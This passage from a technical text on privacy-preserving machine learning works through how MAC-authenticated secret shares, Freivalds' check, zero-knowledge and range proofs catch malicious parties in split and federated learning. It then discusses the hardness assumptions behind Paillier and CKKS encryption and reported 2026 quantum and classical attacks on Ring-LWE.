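Suppose the second server changes its share of z from 49 to 54, so the revealed value is 7. Each server multiplies its share of α by 7 and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. This gives 81 and 58, which add up to 42 modulo 97 instead of the 0 that an honest value would give. To pass the check, the second server would have to add 5 × 11 = 55 to its tag share, but it doesn't know that α is 11. A guess would be right once in 97 times here, and almost never with the large numbers used in practice. The servers must commit to their results before revealing them, because otherwise the second could see the first's result and choose one that makes the total 0.

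The same check would catch the client in the Muse attack. Authentication at least doubles the stored shares and the work on linear layers, because the parties store and process a tag for every value. Beaver triples need tags too, and the usual way to check a triple uses up a second one. Each party can still send only two numbers per multiplication, and the parties can check many tags together at the end. They can stop if the check fails, but a malicious party can block the computation by making it fail.

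A client using homomorphic encryption can check a linear layer with a method known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the server's two outputs use the weights (3, 4) and (1, 1), so the embedding (2, −1) should give (2, 1). The client picks secret multipliers, 5 and 7, and sends them encrypted. The server uses them to combine its two sets of weights into 5 × (3, 4) + 7 × (1, 1) = (22, 27), which the client decrypts. An honest result must satisfy

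5 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 22 × 2 + 27 × (−1) = 17

If the server returns (3, 1) instead, the left side becomes 22. For a layer with 512 inputs and 1,000 outputs, checking a result takes the client 1,512 multiplications instead of 512,000. With CKKS, the client has to allow for rounding, so very small changes can pass the check. The client also cannot tell from this check whether the server used the wrong weights from the start.

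Zero-knowledge proofs can cover more complicated computations. They convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private values behind it. *Mathematical Proposal for Securing Split Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption and Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) would require the client to prove at every training step that it had computed its embeddings correctly, and the server to prove that it had processed the ciphertexts correctly. If a proof failed, the server would return to an earlier, verified model. The paper treats a valid client proof as evidence that the client did nothing malicious, but a client that runs the correct layers on poisoned records can also produce a valid proof.

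In horizontal learning, clients can prove that their updates lie within an agreed range. If the hospitals had limited the weight to between 0 and 1, the malicious hospital could have raised the average only to 0.55 instead of 0.80. A poisoned update that stays within the range would still pass. A simple range proof splits each number into bits and proves that every bit is 0 or 1. At 16 bits per parameter, the proof for a ResNet-18 update would cover about 180 million bits.

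### What Paillier and CKKS assume

CKKS encryption also depends on a mathematical problem called Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors) staying hard. An attacker sees random polynomials and the product of each with the secret key, with a small error added to each product. The attacker then tries to recover the key or to distinguish the noisy products from random polynomials. Without the errors, the attacker could find the key with ordinary algebra.

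On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some versions of this problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time is n^O(log n) for polynomials with n coefficients, if the rest of the structure stays the same. This grows much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. The algorithm doesn't improve attacks by ordinary computers. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest parameters in current US encryption standards based on related problems.

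Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only when n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, is extremely large, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. CKKS may be more exposed to future improvements in the attack because many of the systems described above use 8,192 or more coefficients, and deeper computations need larger polynomials. The two main standards instead reach higher security levels by combining more polynomials of 256 coefficients.

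Experts disagree about how much this matters. Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) argued in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE should no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that the algorithm may well become faster. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, emphasises in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical resources. Both note that problems without the polynomial structure are unaffected. But switching to them would be especially difficult for CKKS, which uses that structure to process thousands of numbers at once.

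*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026) also describes a possible attack using ordinary computers, which ChatGPT derived when prompted by Nigel Smart. The attack applies to Ring-LWE keys made up of zeros and ones, and assumes that a theorem from recent preprints is correct. It would beat existing attacks only at astronomically large sizes.

A large quantum computer is already known to be able to break Paillier by factoring n, which would let its owner decrypt everything. A feature party that stored BlindFL's encrypted gradients today could later decrypt them with such a machine and read the labels from their signs. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not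 affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on Ring-LWE and similar problems. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.
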